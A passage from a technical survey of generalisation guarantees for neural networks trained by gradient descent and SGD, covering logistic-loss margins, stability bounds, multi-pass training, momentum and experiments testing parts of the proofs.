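The logistic loss is self-bounded, meaning that the size of its slope is never greater than the loss itself. The squared loss is not, because its slope is the residual, which has size √(2ℓ) when the loss is ℓ. At a loss of 0.0001, the squared loss has a slope of size 0.014, while the logistic loss has one of at most 0.0001. Under the logistic loss, examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore hardly move the weights.

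If a single weight w starts at zero and is trained with very small steps on the loss log(1 + exp(−w)), it reaches about 4.6 after a horizon (step size times number of steps) of 100, and the loss is 0.01. After a horizon of 10,000, which is a hundred times longer, w has only doubled to about 9.2, and the loss is 0.0001.

The downward curvature also shrinks, because the slope of the logistic loss replaces the residual. For the training loss, this curvature is at most L_S(W)/√m, which is the self-bounded weak convexity that Taheri and Thrampoulidis use.

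### The margin under the tangent kernel

How far the weights must travel to reach a low loss depends on the margin of the data. The training set has margin τ > 0 under the neural tangent kernel if there is a direction U in weight space, of length 1, such that

y_i⟨∇f_{W_0}(x_i), U⟩ ≥ τ for every example i

Moving the weights along U then improves the output on all the examples at once, at a rate of at least τ.

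Suppose the initial output is zero. In the linearised network, moving a distance r along U makes y f_W(x) at least rτ on every training example, so the loss is at most exp(−rτ). A distance of log(T)/τ therefore reduces the loss to at most 1/T. With τ = ½, this distance is about 18 for T = 10,000 and 28 for T = 1,000,000.

The width can be small because the weights travel such a short distance. For a smooth network with one hidden layer, the error of the linear approximation at distance r is at most r²/(2√m). The width m has to be of order r⁴, which is (log T)⁴/τ⁴, to keep this error below a constant. In the regression analysis, the weights could travel as far as √(2ηT), and stability required a width of order (ηT)³.

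The size of the margin matters, and a positive margin is not enough by itself. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) show in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* that every training set without parallel inputs has a positive margin, whatever its labels. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin τ_0, a very wide ReLU network has a margin of at least τ_0/2, because each input activates about half of the units. They also study "noisy XOR" data, in which the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero and the other d − 2 coordinates are irrelevant. No linear classifier can learn this rule, but the margin is still at least 1/(60d).

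If the labels are random, the margin τ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.0022. The best classification bounds are of order 1/(nτ²), which is then at least 20, far too large to guarantee anything. We can therefore use the margin, but not the number of parameters, to distinguish true labels from random ones.

### One pass of SGD: from regret to test error

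The first results of this kind for SGD considered a single pass, in which every step uses a fresh example, and did not use stability. The weights W_t depend only on earlier examples, so their expected loss on the next example equals their population risk. The average loss that SGD incurs just before each step therefore equals, in expectation, the average population risk of the iterates, which leaves no generalisation gap to bound.

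What remains is to bound those losses. In online learning, the regret is the amount by which their total exceeds the total loss of a fixed comparison network V on the same examples. Following the distance from W_t to V bounds it, as in the analysis of the training loss. For a convex loss with gradients of length at most G,

Σ_t ℓ_t(W_t) ≤ Σ_t ℓ_t(V) + D²/(2η) + ηG²n/2

where ℓ_t is the loss on example t and D is the distance from W_0 to V. We divide by n, take expectations and choose η = D/(G√n). The average population risk is then at most L(V) + DG/√n. This step from regret to risk is online-to-batch conversion. It fails once an example repeats, because the weights already depend on that example. It therefore does not cover the SGD of Lei, Jin and Ying's theorems, which draws with replacement.

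Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, applied this argument to deep ReLU networks, whose loss is almost convex near random starting weights. Their step size is of order R/(m√n), where R sets how far the comparison networks may lie from the starting weights. If the weights are rescaled so that they start at size about 1, the step size becomes of order R/√n and the horizon is of order R√n.

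They bound the probability that a randomly chosen iterate misclassifies a new example. The bound is four times the average training loss of the best linearised network within that distance, plus a term of order LR/√n, where L is the depth. The required width is of order n⁷, which is 10^28 for 10,000 examples, ignoring other factors. The factor of four also makes the bound weak on noisy data. If the best linearised network has a loss of 0.2, the bound cannot fall below 0.8.

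Ji and Telgarsky used self-bounding to improve both the rate and the width for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The slope of the logistic loss is at most 1 in magnitude and never exceeds the loss itself, so the squared gradient is also at most the loss. With a step size of at most 1, the term ηG²n/2 can therefore be absorbed into the left-hand side of the regret bound, and the step size need not shrink as n grows. The comparison network is at a distance of order log(n)/τ, so the average loss is of order 1/(nτ²), up to logarithmic factors. To guarantee an average test error of ε with probability 1 − δ, their theorem requires about 1/(τ²ε) examples and a width of order (log(1/δ) + log²(1/ε))/τ⁸.

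The two papers also differ in how they turn bounds on expected values into high-probability bounds. Cao and Gu add a term of √(2 log(1/δ)/n), which is 0.024 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Ji and Telgarsky use the slope of the loss, which lies between 0 and 1 and is at least ½ whenever the network misclassifies an example. A concentration inequality that exploits small slopes adds only 0.0024 to the error bound.

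The dependence on the margin is still severe, since the factor 1/τ⁸ is 10⁸ when τ = 0.1. Ji and Telgarsky prove that some dependence is unavoidable for this method. They show that on noisy XOR data with d ≥ 20, if a network has at most √(d − 2)/4 units, then with probability at least ½ its starting gradients cannot separate certain sets of four examples.

### Gradient descent reaches the same rate

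For gradient descent (GD), Ji and Telgarsky obtained only a bound of 1/(τ²√n), because every step reuses the whole sample, so online-to-batch conversion does not apply. Taheri and Thrampoulidis used a stability argument to improve this to 1/(nτ²), up to logarithms, for smooth networks with one hidden layer.

Replacing one of the n examples pushes two runs of GD apart by at most η/n times the losses on the old and new examples at each step. Averaged over the examples, these pushes add up to order

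(η/n) × (sum of the training losses)

The distance argument shows that η times the sum of the training losses is at most of order (log T)²/τ². Later steps can magnify the pushes by a growth factor whose exponent is η times the sum of the downward curvatures. This exponent is of order (log T)²/(τ²√m), so it stays bounded if m is of order (log T)⁴/τ⁴. The training loss must also stay small on the line between the two runs, and Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove that it does at this width.

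With the squared loss, the same calculation gives a weaker result even without noise, because the downward curvature is proportional to the square root of the training loss, and its sum over the steps can still grow like √(ηT).

Their theorem allows a constant step size of up to 3, if smoothness permits. Suppose τ = ½, the initial output is at most 1 in absolute value, and the bounds on the inputs and the activation's derivatives are all 1.

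| Examples n | Steps T | Required width | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 billion | 1.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.1 billion | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 11.4 billion | 0.040 |

The first bound is useless, since a network that outputs zero on every input has a loss of only 0.69. But a hundred times as much data requires only four times the width, and training a hundred times longer on the same data less than doubles the bound. T is still limited for a fixed network, though the limit grows exponentially with the fourth root of the width. Taheri and Thrampoulidis cover only GD and leave SGD to future work.

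Lei and colleagues' 2026 paper on ReLU networks with one hidden layer proves the same rate with high probability. A ReLU unit acts linearly on an input unless training changes the sign of the weighted sum it receives. In a wide network this sign changes for few units, and the proof bounds their effect separately. The step size can be up to 16/5, the horizon is n, and the width is of order 1/τ⁸ times powers of log n. The theorem covers only GD and bounds the average risk over the iterates.

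Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extend the stability argument to smooth networks with L hidden layers. The required width is of order (log(n)/τ)^(6L+4), because a deep network's Hessian grows quickly as the weights leave their starting values. This width is polylogarithmic in n but can be enormous. For three hidden layers, τ = ½ and n = 10,000, it is about 7 × 10^27 before constants, close to the 10^28 given by Cao and Gu's n⁷. At a million examples, the advantage over n⁷ is much larger, with a width of about 5 × 10^31 compared with 10^42. The rate also contains a factor exponential in L. These theorems are for GD, and the paper's only SGD result concerns one artificial XOR problem with a very large step size.

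*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* removes the exponential factor, proving a rate of L⁶/(nτ²), up to logarithms, for GD with a horizon of order n. The proof controls the network's outputs on a finite grid of inputs, then extends this control to the inputs in between. The number of grid points is exponential in L, but only its logarithm enters the bound. The paper's comparison table lists a width of order L^16/τ⁸, which is enough for the training loss bound, but the population risk theorem requires an additional factor of n³d, where d is the input dimension. Whether a polylogarithmic width suffices here is an open problem.

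The table lists the theorems for separable data and omits logarithmic factors from the rates. The rate in Cao and Gu's row holds if the linearised networks fit the data well at a fixed R.

| Result | Algorithm | Hidden layers and activation | Step size | Horizon ηT | Width | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | One-pass SGD | Many, ReLU | 1/√n, rescaled | √n | n⁷ | 1/√n |
| Ji and Telgarsky | One-pass SGD | One, ReLU | Constant | n | Polylog(n)/τ⁸ | 1/(nτ²) |
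| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | GD | One, smooth | Constant | n | (log n)⁴/τ⁴ | 1/(nτ²) |
| Lei and colleagues (2026) | GD | One, ReLU | Constant | n | Polylog(n)/τ⁸ | 1/(nτ²) |
| Taheri and colleagues | GD | L, smooth | Constant | n | (log(n)/τ)^(6L+4) | exp(O(L))/(nτ²) |
| *Deep ReLU Classification* | GD | L, ReLU | At most 4/(5L) | n | n³dL^16/τ⁸, times logs | L⁶/(nτ²) |

### When the labels are noisy

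The next table compares separable classification with noisy regression. The regression column uses the stability results at α = 1. For smoother targets, kernel results such as those of Zhou and colleagues give faster rates, again with a width polynomial in n.

| | Separable classification, logistic loss | Noisy regression, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible risk | Zero, approached but never reached | At least half the noise variance |
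| Gradient on an example with loss ℓ | At most ℓ | At most √(2ℓ) |
| Growth of the GD gap bound with training | (log T)² | ηT |
| Horizon for GD | Order n, and longer does little harm | Order √n |
| Rate | 1/(nτ²) | 1/√n |
| Width | Can be polylogarithmic in n | n^1.5 |

Noisy labels move classification towards the right-hand column. Suppose that for every input, 20% of labels belong to the less likely class. The best output is 1.39 in favour of the more likely class, and the lowest possible risk is 0.50. If training continues until the outputs have size 9.2, the population risk is about 1.84, even if every output favours the more likely class. The classification error in that case is still 20%, the lowest possible, but the network is far too confident when it is wrong.

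The margin τ also shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. It can be at most half the distance between the gradients of any two inputs with opposite labels, and a larger sample contains closer pairs of such inputs. As τ shrinks, the distance log(T)/τ grows.

If training instead stays near the best achievable risk, the sum of the training losses is no longer bounded. The stability bound then contains the same noise term as in regression, (ηT/n)L(W*). For a comparison network at a fixed distance, the best horizon is again of order √n, so early stopping is needed again.

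Taheri and colleagues prove a result of this form for deep smooth networks. With a constant step size and T = √n steps of GD, the excess risk is of order (D² + L(W*))/√n, where D is now the distance from W_0 to the network with the lowest population risk. The downward curvature no longer fades during training, and the required width is of order n^(3L+3). Even with one hidden layer, this width is n⁶, or 10^24 for 10,000 examples.

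*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) compares GD with the best of all functions instead of the best network. It shows that early-stopped ReLU networks with one hidden layer can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk for any distribution with bounded inputs. The sigmoid of the output, 1/(1 + exp(−f_W(x))), also approaches the true probability of the class y = +1. For a target excess risk of order ε, the paper uses at least 1/ε² examples and 1/(8ε) steps, so the number of steps is again of order √n when n = 1/ε².

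The required width depends on whether the distance from the initial weights to a good network is known in advance. If it is, and training stops once the weights have moved that far, a width of order ε^(−8) is enough. Without knowing the distance, one needs a width of order ε^(−40/3). For ε = 0.1, these widths are 10^8 and about 2 × 10^13, ignoring constants and problem-dependent factors.

Early stopping can also help when some training labels are corrupted. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that GD can fit the correct labels while the weights are still close to their starting values, even if a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. The weights have to move much further to fit the wrong labels as well.

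None of this proves that early stopping is necessary. Ji and colleagues show that with a single input variable, any rule that fits every label and does not vary too much between neighbouring examples fails to reach the best test error on noisy data. For example, with 20% noise and plenty of data, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong about 32% of the time, because noise can affect either the copied label or the new one. Some rules that fit every label do better as the number of input variables grows, and Ji and colleagues do not rule out that fully trained networks are among them.

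## How many passes over the data do the guarantees allow?

In a single pass over fresh examples, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk, so the online-to-batch argument did not need to bound a generalisation gap.

Once examples repeat, SGD minimises the empirical risk rather than the population risk, and a proof needs stability to show that the population risk falls too. The theorems of Lei and colleagues cover SGD that draws with replacement, where the first repeat comes early, after about 125 draws on average with 10,000 examples.

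### More passes require smaller steps

The stability theorem of Lei and colleagues limits the step size and requires a wide network, but it does not otherwise limit T. Let K = T/n be the number of passes, and suppose the training loss stays near some level L̄. For large K, the bound on the generalisation gap is then about

4eρηK·L̄ + 4(eρηK)²·L̄

Near the best network, L̄ is close to L(W*). Since ηK = ηT/n, the gap is of order (ηT/n)·L(W*) as long as ηT/n is small. For one pass, the gap was of order η·L(W*). The extra factor of K arises because the same example is used in repeated updates.

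The table shows the full bound for n = 10,000 and ρ = 2, as a percentage of the training loss.

| Passes K | Bound with η = 0.01 | Bound with η = 0.01/K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 60% | 28% |
| 5 | 155% | 25% |
| 10 | 358% | 24% |
| 100 | 14,100% | 23% |

With a fixed step size, the horizon ηT grows in proportion to the number of passes K, so ten passes require a network a thousand times wider than one pass does. Dividing the step size by K keeps both the horizon and the required width roughly constant.

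Lei and colleagues state their excess risk theorem only for T of order n. This allows any fixed number of passes, but not a number that grows with n. The proof appears to extend further. If ηK stays bounded, the terms that depend on K do not change the order of the width condition, and the excess risk is at most of order

Λ(1/(ηT)) + (ηT/n)·L(W*)

This is their bound for gradient descent (GD). The best horizon is still n^(1/(1+α)), so K passes require a step size of order n^(−α/(1+α))/K. For α = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 for one pass and 0.001 for ten. In this analysis, extra passes with proportionally smaller steps multiply the computation but leave the rate unchanged.

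### Smooth convex losses allow any number of passes

For smooth convex losses, the same rule holds without any condition on width, and it covers SGD with momentum. Momentum keeps a weighted sum of past gradients and moves the weights along it:

q_t = θq_{t−1} + g_t
W_{t+1} = W_t − ηq_t

Here g_t is the gradient on the example drawn at step t, and θ is a number in [0, 1). Plain SGD has θ = 0. If every gradient were the same vector g, q_t would approach g/(1 − θ), so the effective step size is η/(1 − θ). At θ = 0.9, this is ten times η.

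*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* bounds the excess risk of the average of the weights. If T is at least of order n/(1 − θ), it recommends the following choices, up to constants:

| Risk of the best model | Step size η | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| L(W*) ≥ 1/n | (1 − θ)√n / (T√L(W*)) | √(L(W*)/n) |
| L(W*) < 1/n | (1 − θ)n/T | 1/n |

In both rows, the step size is inversely proportional to T, so the effective horizon ηT/(1 − θ) does not depend on the number of passes. With n = 10,000 and L(W*) = 1, the effective horizon is 100. Ten passes then require a step size of 0.001 without momentum and 0.0001 with θ = 0.9.

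Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation. At a fixed step size η, the stability bound worsens as θ grows, by a factor of up to order (1 − θ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 at θ = 0.9. In long runs the factor is only 1/(1 − θ), and multiplying η by 1 − θ cancels it. The theorem requires runs long enough for this smaller factor to determine the order of the bound, so momentum does not change the rate at the recommended step size.

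These guarantees hold on average, and the worst case can be much less favourable. The paper discusses an earlier result on Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a form of momentum, run with full gradients. On one specially constructed smooth convex problem, the method's uniform stability worsens exponentially with the number of steps.

The noise level L(W*) enters these bounds because they contain the training loss. The paper points out that replacing the training loss with its excess over the minimum, which training can reduce to nearly zero, could give a rate of 1/n even with noisy data. That rate would contradict the known lower bound of order 1/√n for smooth convex problems.

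### When extra passes improve the result

More passes can help when gradient noise is the main source of error. In the kernel analysis in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, for example, several passes with smaller steps reduced the noise and still left a long enough horizon to fit the signal.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, calculate how much the extra passes help in linear regression. They shuffle the data before each pass and use the best constant step size. They measure the benefit by the effective reuse rate, the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for one pass to do as well as K passes over the original data.

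If every direction has positive curvature, the reuse rate is close to K as long as K is much smaller than log n, so another pass is worth almost as much as new data. When K is much larger than log n, the reuse rate levels off at

(average curvature / smallest curvature) × (log n)/4

If the average curvature is ten times the smallest, this limit is about 23 passes for 10,000 examples and 35 for a million. The limit exists because smaller steps remove gradient noise but not the error of the least-squares solution. With n examples, d weights and label noise of variance σ², that error is σ²d/(2n), however long training lasts.

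The theorem covers only K up to order n^0.1. Ignoring constants, n^0.1 exceeds log n only for more than about 3 × 10^15 examples, so the levelling-off result applies to extremely large datasets. Yan and colleagues chose the exponent 0.1 for convenience and say that it may not be tight. Part of the gain from extra passes comes from using a constant step size. With a suitable decaying step size, one pass already avoids the factor log n, and further passes can improve the result by at most a factor of order the condition number.

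Experiments on language models agree with the general pattern. Yan and colleagues trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens and found that the number of useful passes grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size. In an earlier formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023, the value of repetition depended only on the number of passes. Under that formula, four passes were equivalent to having 3.7 times the original data, and no number of passes was equivalent to more than about 16 times.

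### Without smoothness, a second pass can ruin the result

These results for convex problems all use smoothness. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied convex losses whose gradients are bounded but may jump. They constructed a problem on which, with probability at least ½, the excess risk from the end of the second pass onwards is at least of order

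η√T + 1/(ηT)

until it reaches a constant. The usual step size for one pass is of order 1/√n, which guarantees an excess risk of the same order. After a second pass with that step size, η√T is about √2, so the excess risk can be of constant order, however large n is.

The first term comes from the distance between two runs whose samples differ in one example. If the loss is smooth and convex and η ≤ 2/ρ, a step on an example that both samples share never increases this distance.

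Convexity alone does not stop the two runs from moving apart. If no gradient is longer than G, each step with step size η can add up to 4η²G² to the squared distance between them, even when both runs use the same example. After T steps they can be 2ηG√T apart. This distance does not depend on the number of training examples n, so more data does not reduce it.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same order for up to n passes. The table compares this bound with the smooth convex bound for plain SGD, with n = 10,000, L(W*) and the other constants set to 1, and the risk capped at 1.

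| Passes | Step size η | Smooth loss | Non-smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Halving the step size is enough to allow two passes over the data when the loss is smooth, but not when it is non-smooth. The best step size for the non-smooth bound is T^(−3/4), where T is the number of steps, and it gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). Reaching order 1/√n with n training examples then takes about n passes.

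The bad problem uses a set of more than 2^n well-separated directions in weight space. Each example is a random subset that contains each direction with probability ½, and the loss on that example rises if the weights move far enough towards any direction in its subset. A particular direction has a 2^(−n) chance of being absent from all n training examples, so with more than 2^n directions, the probability that at least one is absent from all of them is at least ½. Moving far enough towards that direction raises the loss on about half of all new examples without raising this part of the training loss.

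During the first pass, the weights hardly move, but tiny changes in them encode which examples SGD has drawn. Another part of the loss then moves the weights in the bad direction. This requires a gradient that can jump when the weights change slightly, which smoothness rules out. The weights cannot move this way before SGD has seen all the data, because that would contradict the guarantee for one pass. If SGD draws with replacement, seeing every example takes about n log n steps, or roughly nine passes for n = 10,000, and the lower bound applies after a multiple of that time.

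Stability therefore cannot explain why the first pass works for these losses. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that one-pass SGD with a step size of order 1/√n can have nearly optimal population risk and still have a generalisation gap of constant order, because the training loss is much higher than the population risk.

The lower bound describes how the risk scales, but its constants are small, about 1/24,000 in the proof for 34 or more passes. At the usual one-pass step size, the lower bound on excess risk therefore exceeds 1/√n only when n, the number of examples, is above about 570 million. The construction is also not a neural network, so it does not show that ReLU networks, whose loss is also not smooth, overfit on the second pass. Networks with smooth activations satisfy the smoothness assumption, but their loss is not convex.

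### Homogeneous networks: a large step that acts like a small one

For non-convex losses, guarantees that assume only smoothness require step sizes of order 1/t, because the growth factors 1 + ηρ multiply across steps. Ma and colleagues keep this requirement but apply it only to the direction of the weights.

A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network with H weight layers and no bias terms has this property when training changes all the layers. In classification only the sign of the output matters, so predictions depend only on the direction v = W/‖W‖. The gradient of an H-homogeneous loss scales with ‖W‖^(H−1). Dividing the update by ‖W‖ gives the effective step size for the direction:

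η̃_t = η_t‖W_t‖^(H−2)

For H = 3, this is η_t‖W_t‖. If ‖W_t‖ shrinks like 1/√t, a step size of order 1/√t changes the direction of the weights as much as a step size of order 1/t would at ‖W_t‖ = 1. Deeper networks can also have H = 3 if every layer except the last three divides its weights by their norm.

The weights shrink because of an unusual loss, max(0, −y f_W(x)). It is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the output for a wrong one. Setting all the weights to zero would minimise it, so Ma and colleagues measure both the population and the empirical loss at the direction v. The squared length of the weights changes according to

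‖W_{t+1}‖² = ‖W_t‖² × (1 + η̃_t²‖∇ℓ(v_t)‖² − 2Hη̃_tℓ(v_t))

where ℓ is the loss on the example drawn. The last term shortens the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. To ensure that mistakes continue, the theorem assumes noisy labels. Let L_min > 0 be the lowest population loss over all directions. The training loss must stay at or above L_min/2 throughout training.

A condition like this is unavoidable, because a training loss below L_min/2 would mean a generalisation gap of at least L_min/2. But the condition excludes networks that fit their noisy labels, which large networks can often do.

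Under these assumptions, for H > 2, there are step sizes of average order at least t^((H−4)/2) for which

generalisation gap ≤ (Gb)^(1/(a+1)) × (1 + 1/a) × T^(a/(a+1))/n

with

a = (4c/L_min)(L_max + ρ/H) and b = 8c(G + ξn)/(H·L_min)

All the constants refer to weights of length 1. L_max bounds the loss on any example, G bounds the length of the loss gradient, and ξ measures how far that gradient is from the gradient of a ρ-smooth function. The constant c ≥ 1 comes from the step size. The proof fixes the effective step size in advance and computes η_t from the current length of the weights, so it does not directly cover the schedule η_t = 1/√t.

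This bound is the same kind that Hardt and colleagues proved for ordinary 1/t steps, and it allows few passes. When ξ = 0, the gap shrinks as n grows only if T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/a). Since L_max is at least L_min, a is at least 4, so the number of passes must stay below order n^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 examples. Cleaner labels make the limit stricter. With L_min = 0.01 and L_max = 1, a is at least 400, so n^(1/a) is at most 1.02 for the same 10,000 examples. If ξ does not shrink as n grows, as may happen with ReLU, the theorem does not cover even one full pass.

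Ma and colleagues give an example with two weights and the loss (v_1² + 2v_2²)^(3/2). Its constants give a ≈ 34 when c = 1, so n^(1/a) is only 1.3 passes for 10,000 examples and would reach ten passes at about 10^34 examples. A second theorem, which assumes smoothness instead of bounded gradients, raises the figure for 10,000 examples to about 1.5.

The theorem bounds only the generalisation gap. A separate theorem for H = 3 shows that the training loss approaches its minimum at a rate that is a power of T, compared with a power of log T for some step sizes of order 1/t. This second theorem requires every example to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, with a constant above 36·L_max. It also requires that no single gradient be much longer than the average gradient, and that the training loss stay above its minimum by a fixed factor. Ma and colleagues present the two-weight loss as a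 case where the optimisation and generalisation guarantees both hold, but the optimisation theorem as stated does not cover it, because its Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant is about 19.7 and 36·L_max is about 102.

Another approach is to calculate what repeated passes do in a specific non-convex model. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, do this for labels that depend on a few linear combinations of the inputs, as n and the input dimension grow in proportion. In this limit, SGD generally behaves differently from gradient flow, which is the small-step limit of GD. SGD may also converge to local optima with different statistical properties, so a guarantee for GD need not hold for SGD that reuses its data.

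## Do trained networks behave as the bounds say?

Excess risk bounds are hard to check directly on real data because nobody knows the lowest population risk an architecture can achieve. The bounds are also upper limits, so a network that does far better than its bound is still consistent with it. Researchers have therefore tested separate parts of the proofs, such as how far the weights move or how fast the generalisation gap grows.

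### Experiments on parts of the proofs

The stability proofs need the loss to be nearly convex along the training path. When Richards and Kuzborskij trained sigmoid networks with 10,000 GD steps of size 1, the loss stayed nearly convex in all ten repetitions. With inputs of length 1, the smoothness constant ρ of a sigmoid network is only about 0.16, so the theorem allows step sizes up to about 3. But the width it requires for so many steps was far larger than that of the networks tested. Near-convexity can therefore hold at widths far below those for which the theorem guarantees it. The experiment used GD and noise-free labels, so it provides no evidence about the noise term in the SGD bound.

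Zhou and colleagues tested how closely GD on a network follows GD with the infinite-width kernel. Their inputs came from the unit sphere in five dimensions, and the target was a noise-free quadratic function of four of the coordinates. They trained networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 five times each, using a tenth of the largest step size at which kernel GD is stable. The wider the network, the closer its predictions and test error were to those of kernel GD. The squared distance of the weights from their starting values grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which agrees with the bound of order √(ηT) on the distance itself.

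As training continues, the theorem's bound on the squared difference between the two predictions grows like (ηT)⁴, but the measured difference rose briefly and then shrank. Even at a horizon of 10, the theorem requires a width of order 50,000, ignoring constants. The experiment supports the predicted effect of width, but only for GD and for a simple target that suits the kernel. It does not test the additional error of order η under SGD.

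To test a bound on the generalisation gap, Taheri and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to separate two classes of images. For 500 steps of GD, they compared the measured gap with

(2.2/n) × (sum of the training losses so far)

With 12,000 examples and an average training loss of 0.2, this is 0.018 after 500 steps. The bound reportedly followed the measured gap well on photographs of clothing. The networks had 250 to 600 units per layer, whereas the theorem requires more than 10^13 if a good network lies at distance 1 from the starting weights.

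The step size η does not appear in this formula because Taheri and colleagues replaced a factor proportional to η with its largest permitted value. With smaller steps the training loss falls more slowly, so the formula gives a larger bound even though the weights move less. The comparison therefore cannot show how the gap depends on η.

Ma and colleagues did use SGD to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Steps of 1/√t did better than steps of 1/t, as their longer training horizon would suggest. But the experiments measured accuracy and compared only decaying schedules, so they confirm neither a bound on the gap nor the constant step size in Lei and colleagues' theorems.

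They also tested the idea of an effective step size by training a three-layer ReLU network with steps of 1/(t‖W_t‖), which give an effective step size of 1/t. After a search over starting step sizes, this schedule reached about the same training accuracy as 1/√t, and both did better than plain 1/t, so small effective steps did not slow training in this network.

### The required widths and the widths in use

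The stability theorem for SGD limits how long a network of a given width may train. The table applies that limit to the widths of some actual networks, with ρ = 2 and a step size of 0.01. GPT-3 is a large language model from 2020.

| Network | Largest width | Longest horizon | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 1.5 | 154 |
| GPT-3 | 49,152 | 7.1 | 708 |
| Largest network in Lei and Xie's experiments | 262,144 | 12.4 | 1,237 |
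| Needed for one pass over 10,000 examples | 138 million | 100 | 10,000 |

ResNet-18 and GPT-3 have many layers, so the theorem would not cover them at any width. The table includes them only to show the difference in scale. Even the widest network in the table could use only about an eighth of 10,000 examples before the guarantee stopped applying.

A large enough width is sufficient for the bound to hold, but not necessary. The theorem does not cover narrower networks, so a narrow network that predicts well does not refute it, but the theorem also does not explain why that network predicts well. Its loss may be nearly convex despite its small width, or it may generalise for an unrelated reason.

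One way to find out would be to measure the curvature. The stability proof needs width mainly to keep downward curvature at or below 1/(4ηT), which is 0.0025 for a horizon of ηT = 100. If the measured curvature stayed within this limit along the training path and between two runs whose samples differ in one example, much of the proof would apply at any width. Richards and Kuzborskij's experiment does part of this, but it does not cover the losses on single examples, which the SGD proof needs.

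### Feature learning

In feature learning, training changes the hidden layers enough to produce new features that suit the data, whereas in the kernel regime it mostly recombines the initial features. The SGD theorem covers little feature learning because its wide networks stay nearly linear in their weights. Zhou and colleagues call generalisation guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning an important open problem.

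Taheri and colleagues show what feature learning can achieve on the XOR problem, where each input consists of d random signs and the label is the product of the first two. Kernel guarantees need about d² examples. Random starting weights do not distinguish the first two coordinates from any other pair, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs.

Their network has m hidden units with a quadratic activation:

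f_W(x) = (1/(2m)) Σ_k a_k ⟨w_k, x⟩²

The output signs a_k stay fixed, half at +1 and half at −1. The starting weights are random with variance 1/d. SGD minimises the linear loss −y f_W(x) with step size η = m and a fresh batch of n examples at each step.

Each step adds a_k times the batch average of y⟨w_k, x⟩x to w_k. In a very large batch, this average is close to zero in every coordinate except the first two. Let p and q be the unit's weights on those two coordinates. The step changes them to

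p + a_k q and q + a_k p

If a_k = +1, each step doubles the sum p + q, and the first step makes the difference p − q zero. The unit then has p = q, so it responds strongly only when the first two signs agree, which is when the label is +1. If a_k = −1, each step doubles the difference, and the first step makes the sum zero, so the unit responds strongly only when the label is −1. The network's output then has the correct sign.

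Because p + q doubles at each step, about log d steps are enough. At the start, p + q is of order 1/√d, while the other coordinates together contribute about 1 to ⟨w_k, x⟩. After log₂ d steps, p + q has grown by a factor of d, to order √d. For d = 1,000, ten steps increase its typical size from 0.045 to 46.

Real batches add sampling error. In one step, this error is about √(d/n) times as long as w_k, or 41% of its length when n = 6d. It points in a new random direction at each step, so it does not keep doubling as the useful part does. A batch size proportional to d can therefore be enough.

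The growth comes from downward curvature, which the stability proofs are designed to keep small. Along the direction in which p and q increase together, a positive unit's expected loss has curvature −1/m, so a step of size m multiplies p + q by 1 + m · (1/m) = 2. On a single example the curvature can be as large as d/m, which makes the step size 2d times the limit of 1/(2ρ). The theorem can allow steps this large because every batch is fresh, so there is no generalisation gap to control.

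The formal guarantee needs much larger batches than this calculation suggests. The batch size n must be at least d·log¹⁴(d), which is about 5.6 × 10^14 examples for d = 1,000. This minimum is smaller than d² only when d exceeds about 3 × 10^24. The width m can stay constant as d grows, but the permitted probability of failure includes a term exp(−m/16), which is 29% for 20 units and falls below 1% only at 74. In experiments with 20 units and n = 6d, about log d steps were enough for almost perfect test accuracy.

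The theorem guarantees that test accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, but it gives no excess risk bound. The linear loss has no minimum because once it is negative, doubling all the weights makes it four times as negative. The theorem also assumes noise-free labels, and Taheri and colleagues leave corrupted labels to future work.

### Step sizes beyond the smoothness limit

On a parabola with curvature λ, GD diverges if λ exceeds 2/η. Lei and colleagues' condition η ≤ 1/(2ρ) keeps the curvature at or below a quarter of this threshold. Practical training often violates this condition. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues observed that the largest curvature of the training loss often hovers around 2/η or exceeds it while the loss continues to fall, as recounted in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this the edge of stability.

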